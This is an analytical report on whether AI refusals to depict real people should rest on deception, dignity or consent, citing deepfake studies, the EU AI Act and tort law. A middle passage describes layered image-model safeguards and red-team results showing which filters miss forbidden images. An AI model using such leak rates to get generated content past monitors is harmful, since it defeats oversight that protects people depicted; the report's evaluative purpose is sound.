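# Deception, Dignity and Consent in AI Rules on Depicting Real People

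## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that offer AI models for making images, video and voices refuse some requests to depict real people. The ability to make such depictions with AI is fairly new. An image model trained on enough photographs of one person can produce new pictures of that person in settings where they were never photographed. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) call this "likeness generation" in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*. Older face-swapping software required technical skill and existing footage. Its first recorded use was by a Reddit user named "deepfake", who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Current models need only a sentence of text, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the volume at 4 billion images a week across the company's products.

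AI companies publish rules on depicting real people and give different grounds for them: viewers may mistake a fake for the real thing, the person depicted may not have consented, or the picture may degrade that person even if no one believes it is real. This report examines which of these grounds a refusal should rest on and what changes when a company chooses one over another.

This report refers repeatedly to three hypothetical requests. One user asks for a realistic nude picture of a named actor, with a label across it saying it is synthetic. A second asks for a photorealistic picture of a candidate for office under arrest, with no label. A third asks for a cartoon of a president as a baby. None of these users has asked the person depicted for permission, and the candidate's arrest never happened.

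Does the picture deceive viewers, did the person shown consent, and does it degrade that person? The nude deceives nobody who reads the label, the actor has not consented, and most people would call it degrading. The arrest picture looks like a news photograph, so it will probably fool some viewers, and the candidate has not consented. It is harder to say whether it degrades the candidate, because handcuffs are humiliating but much of the damage comes from viewers believing the arrest happened. The cartoon fools no one, the president has not consented, and whether it degrades him depends on how one thinks mockery affects someone in high office.

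So the three questions can have different answers for the same picture. A company that refused every picture lacking consent would refuse all three, while a company that cared only about deception would refuse the arrest and draw the other two. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, and a plausible request for each is not hard to find.

| Deceives? | Consent? | Degrades? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
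| Yes | No | Yes | A fake nude of an actor, posted as a leaked photograph |
| Yes | No | No | A fake photograph of a candidate shaking hands with a union leader she has never met |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A comedian approves a fake clip of himself drunk and sick on stage, and posts it as genuine |
| Yes | Yes | No | A politician approves an unlabelled video of herself speaking fluent Polish, which she cannot speak |
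| No | No | Yes | The labelled nude of the actor |
| No | No | No | A watercolour of a president planting a tree |
| No | Yes | Yes | A man asks for a drawing of himself as a pig, for his own birthday party |
| No | Yes | No | A labelled avatar of an employee who agreed to present a training video |

The baby cartoon is missing from the table because people dispute whether mockery of this kind counts as degradation. If it does, the cartoon belongs in the same row as the labelled nude, yet few people want one rule for both. Either a yes-or-no answer to "degrades" is too coarse, or something else about the cartoon has to count, such as the power of its target or its political point.

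### Basic terms

A *depiction* is any image, video, voice or text that portrays a real person whom others could identify. A person's *likeness* is the set of features by which others recognise them, mainly face, body and voice. Bariach and colleagues prefer a narrower definition of depiction, which covers only visual depictions that are likely to leave viewers unsure whether they represent the person. They derived it from lawsuits over lookalikes and borrowed features. In one, Brophy sued the rapper Cardi B, contending that an album cover put his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of view. Confusion is a sensible test for disputes about who is in a picture, but read literally it would exclude a cartoon that everyone recognises at once. The wider definition is therefore more useful for comparing the grounds of refusal.

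A *deepfake* is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The arrest picture is a deepfake and the cartoon is not. The nude is also a deepfake, even though it is labelled.

*Deceptive harm* is harm that happens because someone believes a fabricated depiction is real. The victim may be the candidate who loses votes or the voter who acts on a false belief. This harm does not occur if everyone who sees the arrest picture knows it is synthetic.

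*Dignitary harm* is a wrong to the person depicted, as someone owed respect, and it can occur even when the picture fools nobody. Courts dealt with something close to it long before computers. In 1858 a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. That complaint seems unlikely to have depended on anyone mistaking a drawing for something else.

*Consent* is the depicted person's permission for a given use of their likeness. If an actor lets a studio scan her face for one film, that doesn't mean she has agreed to appear in an advertisement. Consent is also separate from whether the use degrades anyone. A man who asks for a picture of himself as a pig for his birthday has consented to it, whether or not the picture is degrading.

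*Disclosure* means telling the audience that a depiction is synthetic, through a label, a watermark or an obvious style. *Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means sexual or nude images, including synthetic ones, made or shared without the consent of the person they depict.

Deceptive and dignitary harm differ in how the harm comes about. Bariach and colleagues instead classified harms by the nature of the injury, using seven categories drawn from earlier research, mostly on deepfakes. Their category of reputational harm therefore includes both sexually explicit fakes and a picture of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories online. This grouping works well enough for cataloguing injuries but is less useful for writing a rule about refusals, because a prominent label would have prevented much of the harm from the pope's picture but would help the victim of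 a fake nude much less.

### Where a refusal can happen

A *refusal* is a model or its filters declining to produce what the user asked for. Labelling a picture, altering it and removing it later are not refusals. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published accounts of several layers at which it tries to prevent forbidden pictures.

The *usage policy*, the layer that binds the user, is the company's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's policy, for example, bars certain uses of a person's likeness without consent. A user can break such a rule and still receive the picture, because the policy does not itself block the image and a separate mechanism has to do so.

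A separate document, the Model Spec, covers the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", a statement of intended behaviour written mainly for human readers and usually aimed between the present and three months ahead. Some of its rules are hard limits that no user can lift, and others are defaults that yield to instructions. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) presents the section titled "Stay in bounds" as a comprehensive account of the reasons for refusing.

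Training then has to produce the behaviour the document describes, and OpenAI concedes that training does this imperfectly. It can lag behind a revision of the Spec and can teach a model things OpenAI did not want.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the filters around the model. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes alongside a model.) Suppose a user types the request for the candidate's arrest and uploads a campaign portrait. A classifier checks the text first and may stop the request before it reaches the image model. If the request passes, a monitoring model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, checks the text and the portrait together. Then the image model makes the picture, and the monitor checks it before the user sees anything. A picture that passes carries metadata about its origin and an invisible watermark, but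 these only help people who test the file with the right software, not those who scroll past it on a phone.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, so a user who asks for a candidate in handcuffs might get the candidate at a lectern instead. Training the system to alter a request is not strictly the same as training it to refuse, but it serves the same purpose.

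OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. In the ordinary "instant" mode, these prompts produced 3,112 images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of them (22.0%) violated policy. The filters caught 658 of the 685, and the remaining 27, just under 1% of all the images, would have reached a user. The image check flagged 598 of the violating images. The prompt check flagged 529, but the image check had missed only 60 of those.

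The final result in thinking mode was nearly the same. The grader found 464 violations among 6,944 images, or 6.7%. The filters caught 406 of these and missed 58, again a little under 1% of all images. Better training left fewer violations for the filters to catch, but the filters missed a larger share of them.

These numbers cover every policy category that OpenAI tracks, including violence and sexual content, so they don't give a separate rate for pictures of real people. They also don't describe ordinary use, since every prompt was an attempt to get something forbidden. And they don't count permitted images that were wrongly blocked, so a filter could block every cartoon of a president without lowering its score.

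OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives newer figures. The two models in that release, Sunburst and Flare, let an unsafe image through on 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of those differences is statistically significant. The Images 2.0 rate is also nearly double the rate that the April counts imply for the same model in instant mode, so figures from the two cards are not directly comparable.

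The 2.5 card breaks down the results by policy. The safeguards around Sunburst blocked 89.1% of prompts for forbidden sexual images, and only 10.4% ended in an acceptable picture. They blocked 9.2% of prompts for forbidden political images, and 90.4% ended in an acceptable picture. A user who asks for a forbidden political image will therefore usually get an image, presumably a tamer one than they wanted, though OpenAI does not report how far those pictures departed from the request.

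The only category that explicitly mentions real people is "Other", which includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. Sunburst's rate of unsafe images in that category was 1.64%, again with no separate figure for real people. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* index lists a separate card for that model, so the September figures describe the previous version, 2.5.

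### Why the stated ground matters

The phrase "fabricated or compromising" joins two grounds with an "or". A fabricated picture is a problem because someone might believe it, and a compromising one because of what it does to the person in it. The ground the company had in mind makes no practical difference when a picture is plainly both, but it matters in cases the company did not foresee.

OpenAI explains why rules need interpretation through an analogy to constitutions and case law. A written constitution cannot anticipate every case, so a system of government also needs ways of interpreting it. In the Model Spec, one of these is the opening statement of aims, which should help when it is unclear how a rule applies.

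A rule might ban realistic nude pictures of real people without their consent but give no reason for the ban. A user then asks for a picture of a real actor, nude, as a clay figure. The figure is not realistic in the sense the rule's writers meant, and they never considered clay. If the rule was meant to prevent deception, the filter should allow the picture, because nobody will mistake the figure for a photograph. If it was meant to protect the actor from degradation, the change of material makes little difference and the filter should block the picture.

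In the opposite case, deception is the only ground for refusing. A campaign asks for a realistic photograph of its own candidate comforting families in a flooded town that she never visited. A rule about deception gives a reason to refuse, but a rule about consent and dignity does not, because she has approved the request and the picture flatters her.

This matters more as filters come to rely on judgement. Software that matches pictures against a list of banned subjects can work without a reason for the ban. OpenAI writes in both system cards that it has shifted its evaluations from "raw taxonomy-matching" towards the real risk of a harmful outcome, and its monitor is a model trained to reason about policy. The instructions for such a model have to specify whether the harm is a false belief in the viewer or an injury to the person depicted. Otherwise, the model's choice between them will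 be a guess.

Even when the ground for refusal is clear, a model has little evidence for deciding whether it applies. Bariach and colleagues observe that most of the harms in their taxonomy arise when someone distributes a picture, since the person who generated it already knows that it is synthetic. The model must decide whether to refuse before then, when, as OpenAI acknowledges of its assistant, it rarely knows what the user intends or where the output will go. A filter for deception must therefore predict who will see the picture, while a filter for consent must take the user's word or demand some proof. Degradation is easier to judge from the picture, at least in clear cases, but a stranger and the actor depicted may request the same nude image.

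## Deceptive harm: what goes wrong when a fake is believed

Deceptive pictures can do harm because people treat recordings as evidence. If a fake looks like a recording, some viewers will believe something false, which can harm them as well as the person the belief is about. This argument fails if the picture doesn't pass for a recording, if viewers doubt it, or if the false belief hurts nobody, as is true of many false beliefs. For example, a fake photograph that convinces voters a candidate owns a spaniel is deceptive, but a company has little reason to spend effort preventing it.

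### Recordings as evidence

Most people learn about public events from what others tell them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that relying on such testimony is reasonable partly because speakers have reputations to lose, and that recordings give them a stronger incentive to be truthful. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop".

Recordings sometimes disprove testimony. In 1974 Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape from his office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

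Rini thinks a subtler effect is more important. People who know that somebody may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it truthfully, even if no recording exists. When Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey alleged retaliation, and Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be "tapes" of their conversations. None appeared, but many observers then trusted Comey more, since he must have known a tape could surface and contradict him.

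Rini accepts that the backstop may cover only public events, since few people expect anyone to record what they say at home. A candidate's arrest is a public event that viewers would expect somebody to have photographed, which makes a fake photograph of it easier to believe.

### Whether viewers believe the fakes

People are not very good at spotting fakes, though results vary with the material. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants correctly picked out the deepfake from a set of five videos, when guessing would have given 20%. However, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could tell real faces and voices from synthetic ones better than chance. In *Is this real?* (2026),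 people beat a machine-learning detector on deepfake videos but struggled with still images, which they tended to accept as real.

Any such score depends on the fakes the researchers chose, and fakes are getting better. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes work by Bozkir and colleagues, whose participants were better at detecting faces made by older generators than by newer ones. Participants in a detection task also know they are looking for fakes, while people scrolling through the news usually aren't looking for them.

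A viewer might fail to spot a fake and still not be influenced by it, so detection scores don't measure a fake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, measured belief directly. They filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar that he took a bribe, in a scene made to look secretly filmed. They made a deepfake of the scene by swapping in another actor's face. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans each watched one version and rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes").

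With no warning, the fake confession was about as damaging as the real one. The average rating was 2.14 after the deepfake and 2.18 after the real video, compared with −0.29 in a control group that watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. However, each of these groups had only 37 to 48 people.

### Who is harmed

In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender. It was too crude to fool many of them. A better one could have harmed both the soldiers who laid down their arms on a false order and Zelensky himself, who would have lost authority because of something he never said.

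Often only one of these injuries occurs. The campaign's photograph of its candidate in the flooded town misleads voters but only benefits her. A schoolteacher shown drunk at work in a fake video may lose their job, while the parents who believe it are barely harmed.

A deepfake can harm someone who does not appear in it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claims to have seen a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, drive away from a hit-and-run crash. Whittaker never appears on screen, but people who watched the video thought he was guiltier than people who had only read about the crash did. If he had been a real politician, a rule requiring the consent of the person depicted would have protected the woman but not him.

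Fakes can also make people trust recordings less, which harms even people who have never seen a fake. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, credits the philosopher Don Fallis with the basic argument that video of every kind becomes less reliable evidence as faked video spreads. A video of an official taking a bribe, for example, is informative because it is much more likely to exist if the official took one than if he did not.

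Suppose that 1% of officials take bribes, and that a genuine video surfaces in 20% of those cases. At first, convincing fakes surface for only one honest official in a thousand. A viewer who sees a video of an official taking a bribe, and knows nothing else, should put the chance that the official took one at about 67%. Then fakes become easier to make, and convincing ones surface for 5% of honest officials. The viewer should now put the chance at just under 4%. Genuine videos have become much weaker evidence, even though the videos themselves are the same.

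The paper *Real Fakes* (2022) argues that fakes can undermine knowledge even when people's beliefs remain true. Someone who watches a genuine video may form a true belief that the video no longer justifies.

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment contains some evidence of this loss of trust. Some participants read only a general notice that deepfakes exist, which had no significant effect on whether they thought the video they watched was fake. Even so, those who watched the real confession after reading the notice rated Carter's guilt at 1.49 on average, compared with 2.18 without the notice, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.60).

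Guilty people can exploit such doubts. Rini recalls Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official whom a reporter accused of sexual harassment in 2018. When the reporter released an audio recording, Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only heard his voice through his own body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. The same denial would be harder to dismiss today, now that voice cloning is widely available.

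Loss of trust, however, is a weak reason for special rules about real people. A fake video of an explosion reduces trust in video as much as a fake video of a senator, and no single fake makes much difference. People also judge a recording by its source, so the damage is probably smaller for footage from a broadcaster they trust than for an anonymous clip. Harm to individual viewers and to the person shown is a better reason to refuse a particular request.

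### Which facts a fake distorts

Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, ask who is dishonest when a fake circulates, and about what. They treat dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them, in a setting where one understands that others expect facts. A historical novelist who invents a conversation is not dishonest, because readers know the book is fiction.

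Their main example is a pornographic deepfake. Chuck takes a film of two adult actors, Amy and Bob, and replaces Amy's face with that of Dana, a public figure. He posts the result on a forum, hoping that some people will think it is real. Most obviously, the video falsely shows Dana having sex with Bob. It also misrepresents what her body looks like and gives the impression that she was filmed, knew about it and agreed to it. It misrepresents Bob as well, because he made the film with Amy, not Dana.

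Ed, another user of the forum, then posts a link to the video on a social network. If he knows that it is fake and wants others to believe it, he is doing something close to lying. If he doesn't care whether it is real, Flattery and Miller compare his act to bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. If he sincerely believes the video, he is not being dishonest, though sharing it may be wrong for other reasons. In all three cases, the people who follow his link come away with the same false beliefs about Dana, so Ed deceives them even if he doesn't mean to.

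This makes the user's honesty a poor test for a company deciding whether to generate a picture. Flattery and Miller are inclined to think, though they aren't sure, that someone who makes a fake without intending to distribute it is not being dishonest. The user who asks for a picture of the candidate's arrest may want it only as a joke for a friend. But if the friend posts it, thousands of people could believe it and pass it on in good faith by the evening.

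Dishonesty can also be fairly harmless. The charity Malaria No More UK released a video in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages, although he spoke only English and software generated the rest. New York's mayor Eric Adams sent automated phone calls in which his cloned voice spoke the languages of various communities. Flattery and Miller regard the Beckham video as partly dishonest, because the charity knew it misrepresented what he had said and which languages he could speak. They may be right, but it is hard to see who is harmed by overestimating how many languages Beckham speaks. A company that prohibited all content that creates a false impression would have to prohibit this video, so a sensible rule about deception also has to depend on how much harm the false belief will do.

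### What a label can fix

If deception were the only thing wrong with a fake, a label would make it acceptable, as long as every viewer saw the label, understood it and disregarded what the picture seemed to show. This would apply to a fake nude as well as a fake arrest picture, so anyone who still objected to the labelled nude would have to appeal to dignity or consent.

Flattery and Miller think that someone who distributes a labelled deepfake is probably honest if the label is there to prevent deception and the distributor believes it will work. Someone who adds a label only to avoid legal trouble, while hoping that some viewers will miss it, fails this test, as does someone who expects the label not to work.

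Labels often fail in predictable ways. Many viewers never see a disc's packaging or sit through the closing credits, and a YouTube clip may include neither. Someone can crop out a small watermark in the corner in seconds. A large one is harder to remove, but it spoils the picture, so film-makers avoid it. The *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* (2016) used another actor and digital effects to recreate the late Peter Cushing, and carried no notice. Flattery and Miller suspect that some viewers thought he was still alive.

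Putting the disclosure in the content is a cleverer solution, but some viewers may still be fooled. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party published a fake video of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. At the end, the fake Trump says climate change is fake, "just like this video". Rini notes that some commenters seem to have taken it as real anyway.

All of these labels fail because viewers miss them or don't take them in. Clark and Lewandowsky tested viewers who had just read a clear warning. Their first experiment, with 175 Americans, compared 75 who read that the John Carter video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" with 100 who watched the control version. The warned group rated his guilt at 0.87 and the control group at −0.40, a large difference (d = 0.96). Afterwards, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said they thought the video was fake. Their average guilt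 rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

In the second experiment, a specific warning lowered the average rating after the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.62, still above the control group's −0.29 (d = 0.60). By that measure, the warning removed a little over three fifths of the video's effect. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. The deepfake with a warning produced an average of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for the real video without one (d = 0.53).

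| Participants who judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official (experiment 2) | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official (experiment 2) | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer (experiment 3) | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer (experiment 3) | 83.3% | 78.9% |

A mistaken label can make people doubt a real video. The rows for real videos show that fewer people believed the official's confession when the researchers falsely told them it was a deepfake.

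Spearing and colleagues found similar results with much larger samples. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants. Everyone read a 399-word briefing on the hit-and-run, and all but a control group then watched the woman accuse Whittaker. Half of the viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was "likely to be false". In the first experiment, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings that other factors did not explain (partial η² = 0.126), and in the second, 6%. In both experiments, viewers who had read the warning still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did.

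In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the witness. Some viewers heard a voiceover introduce her as a respected local doctor, while others heard that she was a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, compared with unwarned viewers who heard she was a doctor. The warning stayed alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Most labels get far less attention, so they may do worse.

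These results call for some caution. Clark and Lewandowsky are also among Spearing's co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent. More importantly, Carter and Whittaker are fictional, so participants may treat a confession in a video as true within the story, as a film audience would. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion. People also know more about a real politician than about John Carter, and that knowledge might help them discount a fake.

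PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of fake videos of politicians that had a similar result. Fact-checks made participants less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the negative feeling faded by the end of the week, but a fake released just before an election could still affect the vote.

These findings complicate the idea that labelling a fake prevents the harm of deception. If a viewer knows that the confession is fake but thinks Carter is guilty because of it, the harm is not strictly deceptive. It is still closer to deception than to an insult, because it depends on what people believe about Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting such content as well as labelling it. Concern about false beliefs can therefore sometimes justify an AI company's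 refusal even when the user promises a label. The case is strongest for realistic pictures that accuse someone of something specific, like the candidate's arrest, because both sets of experiments tested accusations and confessions. It is much weaker for flattering or trivial fakes, which nobody has studied in this way.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act are aimed largely at deception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the purpose of these duties as reducing the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. They also mention human dignity as one of several values that transparency helps to uphold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of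 the Act.

Two of the duties matter for pictures of real people. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must give synthetic output a machine-readable mark. Deployers, who use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. An advertising agency that puts a deepfake of a celebrity in a commercial is a deployer and must label the deepfake. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without technical tools. The label must also appear when viewers first see the picture.

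The Act's definition of a deepfake covers more than people. According to William Fry's summary of the guidelines, the content must noticeably resemble a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or plausibly could, and it must be able to seem authentic to its likely audience. The depiction of the president as a cartoon baby therefore needs no label. A campaign that publishes the fake of the candidate's arrest must label it, but Article 50 does not forbid the campaign from making it.

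Deployers have a lighter duty when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. They must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, as Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains. The word "evidently" excludes ambiguous cases, so a deadpan fake news bulletin might not qualify even if its maker meant it as satire. This fits a law about deception, because unrecognised satire can mislead people just as a hoax can.

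The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that this extension never covered the labelling of deepfakes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the industry federation FEDIL.

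The same amendments ban AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate imagery, with a grace period that also ended on 2 December. Legislators needed this separate rule because, under Article 50 alone, a deployer could have published the fake nude of the actor and met the duty of disclosure by labelling it clearly.

Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement of Article 50. The Commission has tried to help with a voluntary code of practice that includes an optional EU icon. The experiments on warnings raise a more basic objection, since a deployer can comply fully and still leave many viewers believing the accusation. Labelling may also have side effects. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which labelling some misleading items led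 people to assume that unlabelled items were accurate, and other research in which warnings reduced trust in both true and false content.

The Act also leaves a gap around private users. Someone who makes a fake arrest picture for fun and posts it from a personal account may not count as a deployer, and the Commission says platforms that only distribute other people's content do not count either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels, but a picture like this may never have had one. The Act would then require only the provider's machine-readable mark.

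## Dignitary harm: what goes wrong when nobody is fooled

If the labelled nude of the actor still wrongs her, the wrong must lie in how she is treated. People usually call this an affront to her dignity, but "dignity" needs a clearer definition.

### What dignity means

Until about 1830 to 1850, "dignity" mostly meant high rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* sorts the word's meanings into four groups: a poised bearing, living up to standards of conduct, high social position, and the unearned worth or status that all human beings share. Only dignity in this last sense could protect everyone who might appear in a picture.

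Dignity here means a person's standing as someone others may not treat as a mere object or hold up as worthless. The first idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The second is older. In 1672 the natural lawyer Samuel Pufendorf wrote that the last reply of someone facing an insult is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". A nude of someone made on request offends mainly by treating that person as an object, while a picture of a colleague eating from a dog bowl offends by presenting the colleague as worthless.

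The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is close to esteem, and people earn it by their merits. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to what someone is when deciding how to treat them. Dignity calls only for recognition respect, so a voter who thinks a senator is a fool and says so has not denied her standing as a person.

Hurt feelings are a poor guide to whether someone has suffered a dignitary harm. A singer may be upset by an honest photograph in which she looks tired, though the photographer did nothing wrong. And someone who sexually assaults an unconscious woman wrongs her gravely even if she never finds out.

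A falsehood usually damages someone's reputation only if people believe it, but there are exceptions. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, cites psychologists who found that the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as the sentence saying she did. PsyPost describes fake videos of politicians that also did damage among viewers who knew they were fake. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that people blamed and shunned women over deepfakes even when they knew the content was fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that exposing a fake may not restore the victim's standing in their community.

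Even so, damage to a reputation depends on what other people think. The actor's fans may admire her just as much after seeing the labelled nude, but she can still object to how its maker treated her.

Lost income is easier to separate from dignitary harm. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses a 1977 US Supreme Court case about a performer whose "human cannonball" act a broadcaster wanted to televise without his permission. The Court partly wanted to preserve his economic incentive to perform. He stood to lose money although nobody had degraded him, whereas a fake nude of a schoolgirl degrades her and may cost her no income. The two harms often occur together. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* (2023) notes that a victim of deepfake pornography can suffer both emotional distress and trouble at work.

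### Rini and Cohen's three harms

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes three ways a deepfake can injure the person it depicts: virtual domination, illocutionary harm and panoptic gaslighting. They differ in how much they depend on fooling anyone.

Of the harms Rini and Cohen describe, virtual domination is the closest to dignitary harm. They begin with the Reddit forum where users asked for custom pornographic videos, naming the actress and the sex act. The makers put one woman's face on another woman's body without consulting either. The resulting figure belongs to neither woman and has no will of its own. Like a character in a story, it does whatever its maker decides. Yet customers asked for particular celebrities, and sometimes for ex-girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen conclude that power over a specific woman is part of the appeal, and that the videos turn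 real people into "digital toys".

None of these steps requires a false belief, and the customer who orders such a video knows it is fake. Rini and Cohen also think the argument should persuade people who have no objection to ordinary pornography, because a performer in an ordinary film can agree to appear in it, while the target of a deepfake has not agreed. Virtual domination therefore combines two complaints, that the video makes the woman an object and that she had no say in it.

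Illocutionary harm is harm to someone as a speaker, that is, as a person who does things by speaking, such as promising or denying. Rini and Cohen illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but wants to make the man deny it. In a modern version, somebody makes a deepfake of the act. Most people realise it is probably fake, but they laugh, reporters ask coded questions, and the politician eventually has to call a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that he has been harmed even if everyone believes him, because the fake forced him to make a denial he should never have had to make.

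The philosopher Rachel McKinney separates the wrong of forcing someone to speak from the further wrongs that the speech then seems to justify. Those further wrongs do depend on people believing the speech is genuine. In 2016 somebody cut a word from a speech by the governor of Jakarta, known as Ahok, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy, which could not have happened if everyone had known about the edit.

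Forcing someone to issue a denial takes less deception, but perhaps still some. A politician feels little pressure to deny what a cartoon shows. The pressure in the pig case seems to come partly from the few people who aren't sure, so a clear label would presumably reduce it.

Panoptic gaslighting, which Rini and Cohen call their most speculative case, depends on deception more than their other two cases do. The person deceived is the victim herself. Someone floods her social media with slightly altered videos of her recent past until she stops trusting her memory. The idea has some experimental support. In one experiment, participants signed false confessions after watching faked video of themselves cheating at a gambling game, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated.

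In their conclusion, Rini and Cohen say that all three harms involve using "epistemic malfeasance", roughly the abuse of what people know and believe, to manipulate others. This describes gaslighting well but is a strange description of virtual domination, whose customers know they are getting a fake. It also understates their own argument that a fake can wrong someone without fooling anybody.

### How courts have dealt with such wrongs

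A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. American lawyers group some torts together as "dignitary torts", a term that Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, calls a "casebook catchall". Four of these dignitary torts are directly relevant to fake pictures.

| Tort | What the victim must show, roughly | Does it require falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | An offensive invasion of private space or private affairs | No |
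| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct that causes severe distress | No |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that damages reputation | Yes |
| False light | Publicity that gives a false impression a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Yes |

Intrusion fits a hidden camera in a changing room much better than a fake nude. The maker of the fake may have used only photographs that the actor posted herself, and Kirkpatrick doubts that this counts as intruding on anything. Keren-Paz thinks courts should extend intrusion to cover fakes, because an unwanted gaze at what looks like someone's naked body intrudes on them even if the body isn't theirs. Lawyers have already claimed intrusion in what seems to be the first American civil suit over an intimate fake, which a 14-year-old brought against the classmate who made it. The suit's common-law tort claims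 were for intrusion and public disclosure of private facts, not defamation or false light.

The emotional distress tort also does not require a falsehood, but the plaintiff must have suffered distress. An actor who was not upset by the fake nude would struggle to win, even if its maker had treated her just as badly.

Defamation and false light apply only when a depiction is false and also injures the person, so they rest on both deception and dignity. The fake photograph of a candidate shaking hands with a union leader is false but probably doesn't injure her enough. A genuine photograph of her vomiting at a party is humiliating, but it doesn't qualify because it is true. The fake arrest picture meets both conditions because it shows something false about her that makes viewers think less of her. False light covers somewhat more than defamation because the victim need not prove loss of reputation.

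A label can defeat a defamation claim without removing the humiliation. In the English case *Charleston v. NGN*, the makers of a pornographic computer game had put two television actors' faces on other people's bodies. A newspaper printed the pictures with text explaining that they were fake and that the actors had not agreed to them. The actors conceded that the article as a whole was not defamatory, and the court gave no weight to readers who looked at the pictures and skipped the text. Nobody had asked the court whether printing the pictures might be another kind of wrong.

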